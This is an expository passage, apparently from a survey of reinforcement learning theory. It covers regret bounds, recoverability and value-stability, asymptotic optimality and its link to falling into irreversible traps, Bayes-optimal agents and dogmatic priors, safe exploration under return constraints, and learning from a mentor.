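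REGAL is hard to use. In the first version, the right multiple of the span depends on how often the agent will try each action in the coming episode, which it can't know in advance. A second version works if the agent has an upper bound on *H*. A third version needs no such bound, but Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in its proof. They also know of no practical way to carry out the optimisation in the first and third versions.

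### States that the agent cannot reach

Designers often include states that can never occur. In the taxi task, a standard test in which a simulated taxi carries passengers around a grid, a state combines the positions of the taxi and the passenger with the destination. The taxi can never reach 100 of the 500 possible combinations. An optimistic algorithm assumes that an unvisited state might give the highest possible reward and that some action might lead there. In Fruit and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic algorithm UCRL kept searching for the unreachable states, and its regret grew linearly.

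The TUCRL algorithm stops searching for new states only temporarily. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than √(*t*/(*SA*)) times by step *t* without reaching an unvisited state, TUCRL treats that transition as impossible. With *S* = 50 states and *A* = 2 actions, the limit is 100 tries after a million steps and 200 after four million. Because the limit rises, the agent later returns to actions it had stopped trying and has further chances to observe a low-probability transition.

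If *S*′ is the number of reachable states, the agent spends at most about 2√(*S*′*AT*) steps on actions below the limit. TUCRL's regret is at most proportional to *D*′√(*NS*′*AT*), up to logarithmic factors and an early phase in which regret may be linear. Here *D*′ is the diameter of the reachable part, and *N* is the largest number of reachable states that can follow any one action. In the taxi task, TUCRL learned despite the impossible states, and it did about as well as UCRL when Fruit and colleagues removed them.

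Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as the first algorithm to learn efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but they assume that the agent starts in a communicating part. In a multichain MDP, the agent must therefore be able to travel between any two states it can reach from the start. The machine with the scrapyard fails this condition because the fast setting can lead to the scrapyard, which the agent can never leave. TUCRL can therefore handle unreachable states, but not traps like this one.

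Not knowing which states are reachable also increases long-run regret. In communicating MDPs, UCRL's regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Fruit and colleagues show that an efficient learner cannot achieve this if some states may be unreachable. In their example, the agent can either take a certain reward of 1/2 at each step or give it up to try an action that leads, with an unknown probability ε, to a state where it can earn 1 per step. If ε is 0, each attempt loses 1/2, so logarithmic regret allows only a number of attempts proportional to ln *T*, which is about 14 after a million steps. Even an agent that made 100 attempts would miss a transition with ε = 0.001 about 90% of the time, and would then earn only half the available reward. To find such transitions reasonably quickly, the agent has to try the action more often than logarithmic regret allows, even when ε is 0.

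### Recovering at a small cost

The assumptions so far concern finite MDPs. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) consider environments in which observations and rewards may depend on the whole history. There may be no recognisable states to return to, so they assume only that the agent can return to a high level of reward.

They call an environment recoverable if, after any history that can occur, some policy still attains the best upper average with probability 1. A weakly communicating MDP is recoverable because its best attainable average is the same from every state. The machine with the scrapyard is not recoverable.

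Recovery may take a long time, and an agent that keeps exploring may need to recover repeatedly. Ryabko and Hutter therefore define a stricter property, value-stability, by comparing two people. Person B acts optimally from the start, while person A takes *k* arbitrary steps, then learns what the environment is and acts well from then on. The environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B apart from a loss that is small relative to *k*.

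More exactly, let *B*ₙ be the total of B's expected rewards over the *n* steps after step *k*, and let *A*ₙ be the reward A actually collects over the same steps. For every ε > 0, there must be functions *d* and φ such that, after any history of any length *k*, A has a policy for which

P(*B*ₙ − *A*ₙ > *d*(*k*) + *n*ε) ≤ φ(*n*) for every *n*.

The catching-up loss *d*(*k*) must satisfy *d*(*k*)/*k* → 0 as *k* grows. The sum of φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on must be finite, so that large shortfalls eventually stop. Neither function may depend on what happened in the first *k* steps. If *d*(*k*) = √*k*, for example, a million bad steps lead to a further loss of about 1,000 while A catches up, or 0.001 per step already taken.

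A communicating MDP is value-stable with a constant catching-up loss. In the two-state machine example, a bad history can at worst leave the machine broken, a loss of 2 units compared with a working machine.

Ryabko and Hutter show the difference between recoverability and value-stability with an endless row of slot machines, numbered from 0. The agent can play the current machine, move one place up, or move down, and moves earn nothing. If one move down always takes the agent back to machine 0, the environment is value-stable. If each move down covers only one place, machine 0 always pays 1 and the others never pay, the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. It is recoverable because the agent can still reach an average of 1 after any number of moves up. It is not value-stable because, after *k* moves up, the agent needs another *k* moves to get back, which is as long as it has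 already spent.

### What a learner can achieve

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if an agent following it attains the best long-run average in each, without knowing which one it is in. Ryabko and Hutter first proved in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006) that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy. A class is countable if we can number its environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with all environments that a computer program can describe. The 2008 paper adds that if the environments are only recoverable, some policy attains the best upper average in each.

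The proof of the first theorem is easiest to follow when the environments are deterministic. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It assumes that the first environment on its list is the true one, and acts optimally for it until its running average is close to the best value there.
2. It then picks another environment with a higher best value and acts optimally for that one. If the observations contradict it, the agent crosses it off and picks the next.
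3. If the average does get close to the higher value, the agent goes back to its first assumption and repeats the comparison with a smaller tolerance.

An agent can't keep reaching the higher value if the first assumption is true, because no policy can exceed the best value of the true environment. One of the two environments must therefore eventually conflict with the data and be eliminated. After finitely many eliminations, the agent settles on the true environment as its main assumption. It continues to test others, but value-stability keeps the reward lost to each test small relative to the time already elapsed, so the average reward still converges to the optimum.

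When observations are random, a single surprising observation can't rule out an environment. The agent divides the probability that the environment assigns to the history by the probability under a weighted mixture of all environments on the list. It drops the environment when this ratio becomes too small.

Another example shows that a catching-up cost as large as *k* can make learning impossible. The agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. In the basic environment, *a* always gives a reward of 1 and *b* always gives 0. In each of the others, *b* starts to give 2 once the agent has taken *a* at least *s* times, where *s* depends on the environment, and has then taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. After taking *a* 1,000 times, the agent has to take *b* 1,001 times in a row to find out whether *b* will give 2. If it eventually stops testing *b*, it will miss the reward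 of 2 in some environment with a larger *s*. If it keeps testing *b* in the basic environment, its average reward falls to about 1/2 or less by the end of each test, although it could have averaged 1 by always taking *a*. No policy therefore attains the best average in all these environments.

However, value-stability is not necessary for a self-optimising policy to exist. If we remove the basic environment, *b* is certain to yield reward eventually, and such a policy exists even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable.

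The restriction to countable classes also matters. Suppose the agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Every such environment is value-stable, because someone who knows the sequence can start predicting correctly at any moment. But for every deterministic agent, some sequence contains the opposite of each of its predictions, so no such agent can learn all sequences. Ryabko and Hutter leave open what could replace countability.

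Their theorems give only asymptotic guarantees, while the regret bounds for MDPs also cap the loss after a given number of steps.

### The worst-case value

For environments where mistakes can be permanent, Ryabko and Hutter lower the standard. For each possible history, they take the best average the agent can still attain with certainty. The worst-case value is the lowest of these averages, or the limit they approach if none is lowest. Every countable class of environments that satisfy a version of value-stability adapted to this standard has a policy whose lower average is at least the worst-case value in each environment.

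Suppose an agent chooses once between two workshops and can't change later. The highest average reward it can achieve per step is 1 in one workshop and 0.4 in the other, and in both it has to learn how to use the tools. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually earn at least the worst-case value of 0.4 per step, so it rules out agents that never learn to use the tools.

However, choosing the better workshop does not count toward this standard. An agent that enters the better workshop and earns 0.4 also meets the standard, even though the agent could earn 1 there. In heaven-or-hell, the worst-case value is 0, so every agent meets the standard.

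The standard also leaves out environments where the best outcome depends on luck. When the machine with the scrapyard is broken, the best policy averages 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. No policy guarantees an average at least as high as any other policy can achieve, so the theorem does not apply. Ryabko and Hutter suggest expected value as a criterion for such cases but don't develop it.

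### Bayesian agents and asymptotic optimality

Hutter asked in 2002 whether a Bayesian agent is self-optimising for a class of environments whenever some policy is. Such an agent gives each environment in the class a positive weight and maximises the weighted average of its expected total rewards. Hutter proved that the answer is yes if the class is countable.

To prove this, let *w* be the weight of the true environment. The Bayesian agent's regret there, multiplied by *w*, can't exceed its weighted average regret over the whole class. That average can't exceed the weighted average regret of any other policy, because the Bayesian agent maximises weighted reward. Its regret in the true environment is therefore at most 1/*w* times the other policy's weighted average regret. If *w* is 0.01, the bound is 100 times that average, but if the average grows more slowly than time, so does the Bayesian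 agent's regret.

The result is limited because the agent must be given its lifetime *m* in advance, so it concerns a different policy for each lifetime. Hutter avoids this by discounting future rewards with a horizon that grows without limit as the agent ages, which rules out ordinary discounting because its horizon is fixed.

The theorem also requires that a self-optimising policy exist. Hutter shows that one does for communicating MDPs, which he calls ergodic. Over a lifetime of *m* steps, the agent acts at random for about *m* to the power 2/3 steps and then follows the policy that is best according to its estimates. If *m* is a million, it explores for 10,000 steps, or 1% of the time, and its estimates have errors of around 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average losses per step from exploration and from estimation error both shrink in proportion to *m* to the power −1/3. The total regret therefore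 grows like *m* to the power 2/3, which is sublinear but faster than the √*T* growth achieved by later algorithms.

Sublinear regret is also related to asymptotic optimality, the property that an agent's future value approaches the best value attainable from its current situation. An agent in hell has this property, because nothing better than 0 is available there, but its regret is *T*. Asymptotic optimality does imply sublinear regret under two conditions. Early actions must eventually stop mattering, so that the best discounted value still available becomes nearly the same on average whatever the agent did before. The discount horizon must also grow more slowly than the agent's age.

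The first of these conditions depends on the discounting as well as the environment. The two-state machine meets it if the horizon grows without limit, but not at a fixed γ of 0.9, because a working machine then always has a higher discounted value than a broken one.

### Do these assumptions avoid the problem?

The positive results all assume that the agent can recover from mistakes with little loss. This assumption arguably excludes the problem of irreversible mistakes rather than solving it. The theorems apply to a taxi in a simulator but not to a robot near a cliff, which needs a guarantee more. The assumption is still common; Boone and Gaujal's 2025 paper, for example, considers only communicating MDPs.

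Osband and Van Roy reply that problems like heaven-or-hell are "not amenable to meaningful regret analysis". Bartlett and Tewari likewise say that regret guarantees for general MDPs are impossible without a change of criterion. The proof above supports them, since no algorithm can choose correctly without evidence. Fruit and colleagues defend their assumption about the starting state on practical grounds, saying that many standard tasks satisfy it because they reset after each episode. This is true of simulators, but the defence doesn't apply to an agent whose mistakes are permanent.

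The impossibility proof shows that some restriction or a different criterion is necessary, but not that regret is useless whenever it grows linearly. Heaven-or-hell is an extreme case because the agent has no safe option and no reason to prefer either action.

Suppose instead that an agent takes over a working machine and knows that the slow setting is safe. It does not know whether the owner repairs every broken machine or sometimes scraps one, and it considers both equally likely. If the owner repairs every machine, "always slow" earns 0.2 less per step than the best policy. If the owner sometimes scraps one, "always fast" eventually earns 0.6 less per step than the best policy.

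| | No scrapyard | Scrapyard | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.2*T* | 0 | 0.1*T* |
| Always fast | About 0 | About 0.6*T* | About 0.3*T* |

No agent that has to learn on its own can keep its expected regret below about 0.1*T* in the long run. If it stops using the fast setting after finitely many steps, it loses 0.2 per step when there is no scrapyard. If it never stops, it ends up in the scrapyard when there is one. Neither policy in the table has sublinear regret, but the cautious one has a third of the other's expected regret. This ratio depends on the probability the agent assigns to the scrapyard, and the cautious policy has the lower expected regret whenever that probability is above one quarter.

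## Asymptotic optimality and the problem of traps

Regret counts every loss since the first step, including losses that no agent could have foreseen. Asymptotic optimality excludes past losses and compares the agent with the best policy from the situation the agent has reached. It requires only that the difference between them tends to zero.

### Three forms

Let *V*(*h*) be the agent's expected discounted reward after a history *h*, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. Let *V*\*(*h*) be the highest value that any policy could attain after *h*. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the gap *V*\*(*h*) − *V*(*h*) goes to 0 along the histories that the agent itself produces. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes several forms of asymptotic optimality.

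| Form | Condition | Large gaps it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap goes to 0 with probability 1 | Finitely many |
| In mean | The expected gap goes to 0 | Infinitely many, if their probability goes to 0 |
| Weak | The running average of the gap goes to 0 with probability 1 | Infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

The strong form implies the weak and in-mean forms, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and presses the wrong one only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At γ = 0.9, the gap on each of these steps is at least 0.1, so the agent satisfies only the weak form. Another agent divides time into blocks that double in length and, independently for each block, presses the wrong button throughout the *n*th block with probability 1/*n*. Its expected gap goes to 0. But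 the sum of 1/*n* is infinite, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. By its end, each bad block makes up about half of the run so far, so the average gap keeps returning to about one half or more, and the agent satisfies only the in-mean form.

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent meets the strong form for all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. A locked door that may open at any time shows why. If the agent stops checking the door, it may miss the reward behind it. If it keeps checking on a fixed schedule, the gap just before each check equals the reward lost by checking, which doesn't shrink. An agent that checks with probability 1/*t* at step *t* never stops checking for good, but its expected loss per step from checking goes to 0. It makes about 14 checks on average in the first million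 steps.

Even this schedule fails if the door can open only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent would then check on only one of those steps, even if it ran forever.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve the problem by tying exploration to what remains to be learned. Their agent, Inq, assigns an initial probability to each computable environment and then updates them. It considers information-gathering plans of every length. The more it expects a plan to change its probabilities, the more likely it is to take the plan's next step. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value. Because the initial probabilities contain finite uncertainty, Inq has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to 0. By then, it can accurately predict the results of any course of action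 over a fixed number of steps. The proof requires a bounded discount horizon, which ordinary discounting provides.

Two older agents meet weaker forms. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold, and it meets the weak form if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Thompson sampling, a general version of the posterior sampling described earlier, meets the in-mean form. Cohen and colleagues also call it weakly asymptotically optimal, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* leaves that question open. Thompson sampling fails the strong form because it commits to each sampled environment for many steps. In one example, the agent should turn back after the first step of a fruitless detour but has already committed to going on. The gap is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 at γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often. Inq can drop a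 plan halfway because it decides at random at every step whether to continue.

### Optimal inside a trap

Suppose an agent chooses once between a trap, where the reward is always 0, and a room with two buttons that give rewards of 1 and 0.99. One agent enters the trap, and another enters the room and always presses the 0.99 button.

| | Gap after the choice | Regret after *T* steps |
|---|---|---|
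| Enters the trap | 0 | About *T* |
| Enters the room and settles for 0.99 | 0.01 | About 0.01*T* |

As in hell, an agent can do no better than 0 in the trap. So of the two agents, only the one that enters the trap is asymptotically optimal, even though its regret is about a hundred times the other agent's.

The discount factor can make this problem worse. For the machine with the scrapyard at γ = 0.95, the best discounted policy is to run fast until the machine is gone. An agent that always runs it slow fails the test of asymptotic optimality because it has a permanent gap of about 0.06, while an agent that wrecks the machine passes.

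Cohen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 reward ever after is asymptotically optimal but "not very useful". They still think it fair to demand that an agent "make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps, but calls it the only criterion for general environments that is neither trivial nor dependent on the choice of prior.

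### Why the agent must try everything

An asymptotically optimal agent may be unable to avoid traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

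The argument starts from the size of the class, which contains imitations of every computable environment. One imitation gives the same observations and rewards as the original, with the same probabilities, until the agent has performed a certain behaviour ten times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Another does so after eleven times. The behaviour can be anything a program can specify, starting from any situation a program can recognise. On the machine, it could be running fast for two steps from the working state.

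The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1. Individual rewards may reach 1 infinitely often, as long as they don't stay close to 1 for nearly all of the agent's horizon.

Now suppose the situation keeps recurring, but the agent gives up the behaviour after nine tries. Its observations can't rule out the imitation in which the tenth try leads to a reward of 1 forever. In that imitation, the best value is 1 every time the situation recurs. If the agent earns 0.6 per step, it falls short by 0.4 each time, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. Since the imitation belongs to the class, an agent that is asymptotically optimal for the whole class must repeat the behaviour infinitely often. The proof covers one-step behaviours first and extends the result to any fixed number of steps by induction.

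The last step is to show that the agent eventually destroys the machine. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed behaviour would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. In the scrapyard example, running fast for two steps takes the machine from working to scrapped with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The agent's chance of surviving *n* separate tries is therefore at most 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. Because the tries never stop, the machine ends up in the scrapyard with probability 1, even at γ = 0.99, where the best policy is to avoid the danger by running slow.

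The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They admit that the word doesn't fit every case, since a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated. But a person or an autopilot that has lost every means of self-destruction must have lost much of its ability to act.

The theorem applies to any event, so it doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer have any effect.

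For the weak form, the result holds only if the dangerous situation takes up a positive fraction of the agent's time, as the working state does on the machine. An agent that passes a cliff edge only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can ignore the edge and still satisfy the weak form.

### How far the theorem reaches

Cohen and colleagues point out that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free environments were already known to get caught in traps. They consider the new result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. It is weaker because it ignores past mistakes, but its strong form is stricter than sublinear regret in another respect. The agent that presses the wrong button on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails the strong form, even though its regret grows only logarithmically.

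The proof uses the class of all computable environments, but the problem arises even with only two, the earlier machine with a scrapyard and the one without. If there is no scrapyard, settling on the slow setting leaves a permanent gap of about 0.2 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal for both environments must keep returning to the fast setting. It can avoid risking the scrapyard only if it knows enough at the start to rule out one of the two environments.

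The No Heaven assumption leaves open the possibility that an agent could stop exploring if we promised it near-maximal reward forever and it could recognise the promise. Cohen and colleagues add that this would amount to freezing its policy. The assumption isn't needed for Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which try everything whether or not a heaven is available.

The theorem does not establish how soon disaster will occur. Suppose that at each step *t*, an agent takes a 1% risk of destruction with probability 1/*t*. With probability 1, it will eventually be destroyed, but the probability that this has happened is only about 13% after a million steps and 25% after a trillion, and it reaches one half after about 10³⁰ steps. This agent explores too little to be asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, but the example shows that eventual destruction with probability 1 may have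 little relevance to a machine with a working life of ten years.

In practice, the disaster can also come early. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of the three agents on a ten-by-ten grid, where a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap that gave −30 forever. Over 20 simulations, all three kept exploring until they fell into a trap, and they did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

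### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected discounted reward under its prior, which is the weight it initially gives each possible environment. It explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones.

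Cohen and colleagues show how such an agent may stop exploring, using a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1/2. Action *b* either gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Counting steps from 0, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to *b* giving 0 forever and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each *i*. It therefore assigns probability 1/4 to *b* giving 1 from the start.

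Taking *a* forever has a value of 0.5. If the agent instead tries *b* at step 0, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches to *a*, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

The 0.9 arises because a failed try forfeits the reward from the first step, which carries a tenth of the total weight. Early exploration is therefore worth that loss.

Now suppose the agent tries *b* at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that *b* will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if we assume that another try would lead to a reward of 1 forever whenever *b* pays at all, its value at that moment is at most

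(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from *a*. The same calculation gives an earlier cut-off. After a failed try at step *k*, the probability that *b* will ever pay is 1/(*k* + 3), and another try isn't worth its cost if *k* is greater than 8. The agent therefore tries *b* only finitely often if it keeps failing. If *b* starts to pay after the last try, the agent goes on earning 1/2 when it could earn 1, a permanent gap of 1/2.

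Laurent Orseau proved more generally that, for the class of all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal, whatever positive prior it uses. He calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring when further exploration may be fatal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump and find out. He never did, though it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

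Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the machine's owner uses γ = 0.99 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the scrapyard exists. Running fast forever has an expected value of about 0.76, against 0.6 for running slow, so a Bayes-optimal owner starts by running it fast. If the scrapyard does exist, the owner may lose the machine before learning that it does.

### The choice of prior

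Bayes-optimality can also serve as a measure of any policy π. If *w*(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, and *V*(π, ν) is the value of the policy there from the first step, the score is

Σ *w*(ν) *V*(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

Legg and Hutter proposed a score of this kind as a definition of intelligence. It includes the reward an agent loses by entering a trap, because it measures value from the start rather than from wherever the agent ends up.

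The objection is that the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the prior assigns weight 0.999 to a heaven-or-hell environment in which action *a* leads to heaven. Every policy that starts with *a* then scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts with *b* scores below 0.001. Swapping the two actions in that environment swaps these scores.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a more troubling case, the dogmatic prior. We pick any computable policy, however poor, and pair each environment with a twin. The twin behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. If the twins receive 99% of the prior weight, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The agent can't learn from experience which of the two environments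 it is in, because they are identical until it deviates. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

One reply is to allow only natural priors. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language, and we could require a language that is easy to translate to and from a standard one. But a dogmatic prior can still meet this requirement if the policy is simple. With the 99% weight above, its language needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard language's programs, and translating in the other direction adds little. We would also have to choose the standard language.

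Defenders can also point out that, under any positive prior, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so an agent that is doing badly will find out. But it may not learn how much reward it could have earned by acting differently. Hutter's earlier result shows that this problem disappears in communicating MDPs if the horizon grows without limit, but the result doesn't extend to environments with traps.

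The best defence of using a prior is that some prior judgement is unavoidable where mistakes are permanent. In heaven-or-hell, for example, any score that prefers one action must base that preference on something other than data. Asymptotic optimality needs no prior only because it doesn't rank the two actions. A prior also need not be arbitrary. A machine owner who knows how often other owners scrap broken machines can use that knowledge to set the weights, and the dogmatic prior is then only a warning against weights that nobody has checked.

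### Learning and success

Asymptotic optimality measures whether an agent eventually learns to act well from where it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains an example without traps in which this differs from earning a high reward. An agent has 101 buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers the hundred possibilities equally likely presses the first button every time. Over 100 steps, it loses 1 unit of reward compared with an agent that knows the right button. A Thompson sampling agent that draws a new possibility at each step tries about 50 wrong buttons before it finds the right one, losing about 50 units. Only the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal, because the Bayes-optimal agent continues to earn 0.01 less than the maximum at every step.

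Over an endless run, the agent that searches overtakes the other after about 5,000 steps. Under the conditions given earlier for sublinear regret, asymptotic optimality in mean is a reasonable test of long-run success. It can also be enough when someone else deals with the consequences of failure, as when a robot learns in a simulator that restarts after every crash. Even in these cases, it doesn't limit how long an agent can take to learn, so an agent that wastes its first billion steps can still meet the criterion.

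## Measures that account for irreversible mistakes

Ordinary regret includes all the reward lost by entering a trap, but no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in the heaven-or-hell example. Asymptotic optimality is attainable in general environments, but it leaves out that loss. Several researchers have looked for a measure between these two. Some limit the policies that the agent may use, and others compare the agent with a policy it could realistically match instead of one chosen with full knowledge of the environment.

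### Keeping a way back

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter stays so low that shutting off the motor still gives a safe landing. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this habit into a constraint. The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy until a random moment, the recall time, when it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

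P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for chance events, the recall time and the agent's uncertainty about the MDP. The user chooses the safety level δ, and the agent picks the δ-safe policy that maximises its reward plus any exploration bonus. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require certainty, because most physical systems have a small chance of breaking no matter what the agent does.

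Their worked example has a start state S, a second state B, a sink state that the agent can't leave, and three actions. The policy that takes *a*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on is safe at level 0.8. The policy that takes *a* once and then *c* forever ends in the sink with probability 1. Both policies take *a* in S and pass through B, so we can assign a safety level only to a whole policy, not to that action or state.

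The machine with the scrapyard is another example. If the working state is home, each fast step has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of losing the machine for good. An agent that takes *k* fast steps and then stays on slow can still get home with probability 0.98 to the power *k*. If the recall comes late, a safety level of 0.8 allows 11 fast steps (0.801) but not 12 (0.785). Eleven fast steps cause about one breakdown on average, so the agent learns very little about how often the owner scraps broken machines.

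The recall time matters as much as δ, because the definition averages over it. If the recall comes with probability 0.1 before each step, "always fast" has a safety level of 0.86, although it wrecks the machine with probability 1 in an endless run. If the recall comes with probability 0.01, the safety level is 0.37. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replans at every step with the current state as the new home, so it does not count risks the agent has already taken. With a recall probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.8, an agent that replans could keep choosing the fast setting until it wrecks the machine.

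An agent that doesn't know the MDP must have one return policy that works across the possibilities. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's counter-examples, two MDPs are equally likely, and the way back is up in one and left in the other. A way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which one to take. Averaging the transition probabilities is also misleading. Suppose a gate on the way home is always open with probability 0.8 and always locked otherwise. In the averaged MDP, each attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through, but its real chance of getting through is only 0.8.

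Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged MDP and subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition. The penalty for trying the gate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. In the averaged MDP, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The estimated risk of failure is twice the true risk, but the error is on the safe side, and an efficient algorithm can find the best policy under the stricter constraint.

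A test of the method used a simulated rover that explored a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
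| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious constrained rover learned more. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 on the averaged MDP but no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one. These figures come from a single map, but in randomly generated grid worlds the safety constraint also increased the share of squares the agent explored.

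The safety level does not count harm that the agent can undo. In the machine without the scrapyard, every policy is safe at every level, including one that spends most of its time waiting for repairs. The agent may also take arbitrarily long to return, although Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version with a deadline.

Moldovan and Abbeel's safety constraint, which requires that an agent can return when recalled with probability at least δ, also restricts irreversible changes for the better as much as those for the worse. For example, if a region guarantees reward but has no way back, and the recall comes late, an agent with δ = 0.8 may enter it with probability at most 0.2. Ryabko and Hutter's notion of recoverability avoids this problem because it concerns returning to high reward rather than to a particular state. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can also constrain expected total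 reward, which would let the agent enter the region, but the user then has to decide how much reward is enough.

### Regret against a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and runs separately for *T* steps. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, regret is about *T*. The agent should keep both regret and the number of questions sublinear in *T*, so that it performs about as well as the mentor and asks less and less often.

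Asking a mentor avoids the heaven-or-hell problem because the proof of that result relies on the agent having no evidence before its first action. The mentor's answer provides evidence without the agent having to try either action. But the mentor can be wrong, and an agent that follows its mentor into hell still has zero regret relative to the mentor.

The theorem allows infinitely many states and traps, and the agent needs no feedback except the mentor's answers. It rests on three main assumptions:

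- **The agent can carry advice over to similar states.** Each state is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Suppose the agent is in state *s* but takes the action that the mentor would take in state *s*′. The probabilities of the next states may then differ from those under the mentor's action in *s* by at most a constant *L* times the distance between *s* and *s*′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.
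- **The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.** With two actions, the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which it contains a policy for every combination of actions.
- **States don't concentrate too much on rare cases.** No set of states may be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution. The theorem also holds without this condition if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

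The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action from questions that it asks at random times. At each step, it predicts the mentor's action in the current state. It then looks for earlier states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, and in which the mentor chose that same action. If one of them is close enough to the current state, the algorithm takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

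We can follow the proof with *n* = 1, *L* = 1 and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. The agent asks about 31,600 questions at random times, which is *T* to the power 3/4. Its predictions are then wrong about 32 times.
2. It follows a prediction only if a suitable earlier state lies within 0.001. Each wrong prediction therefore changes the probabilities of the next states by at most 0.001.
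3. Together, the wrong predictions have a chance of at most about 0.032 of leading the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone.
4. Such a detour may be irreversible and lose up to 1 per step for the rest of the run. The regret is therefore at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000, or 3.2% of the steps.

In *n* dimensions, both regret and the number of questions are at most proportional to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows this bound divided by *T*.

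| Dimension *n* | Exponent | Bound per step after a million steps | Steps until the bound is 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.032 | 10⁴ |
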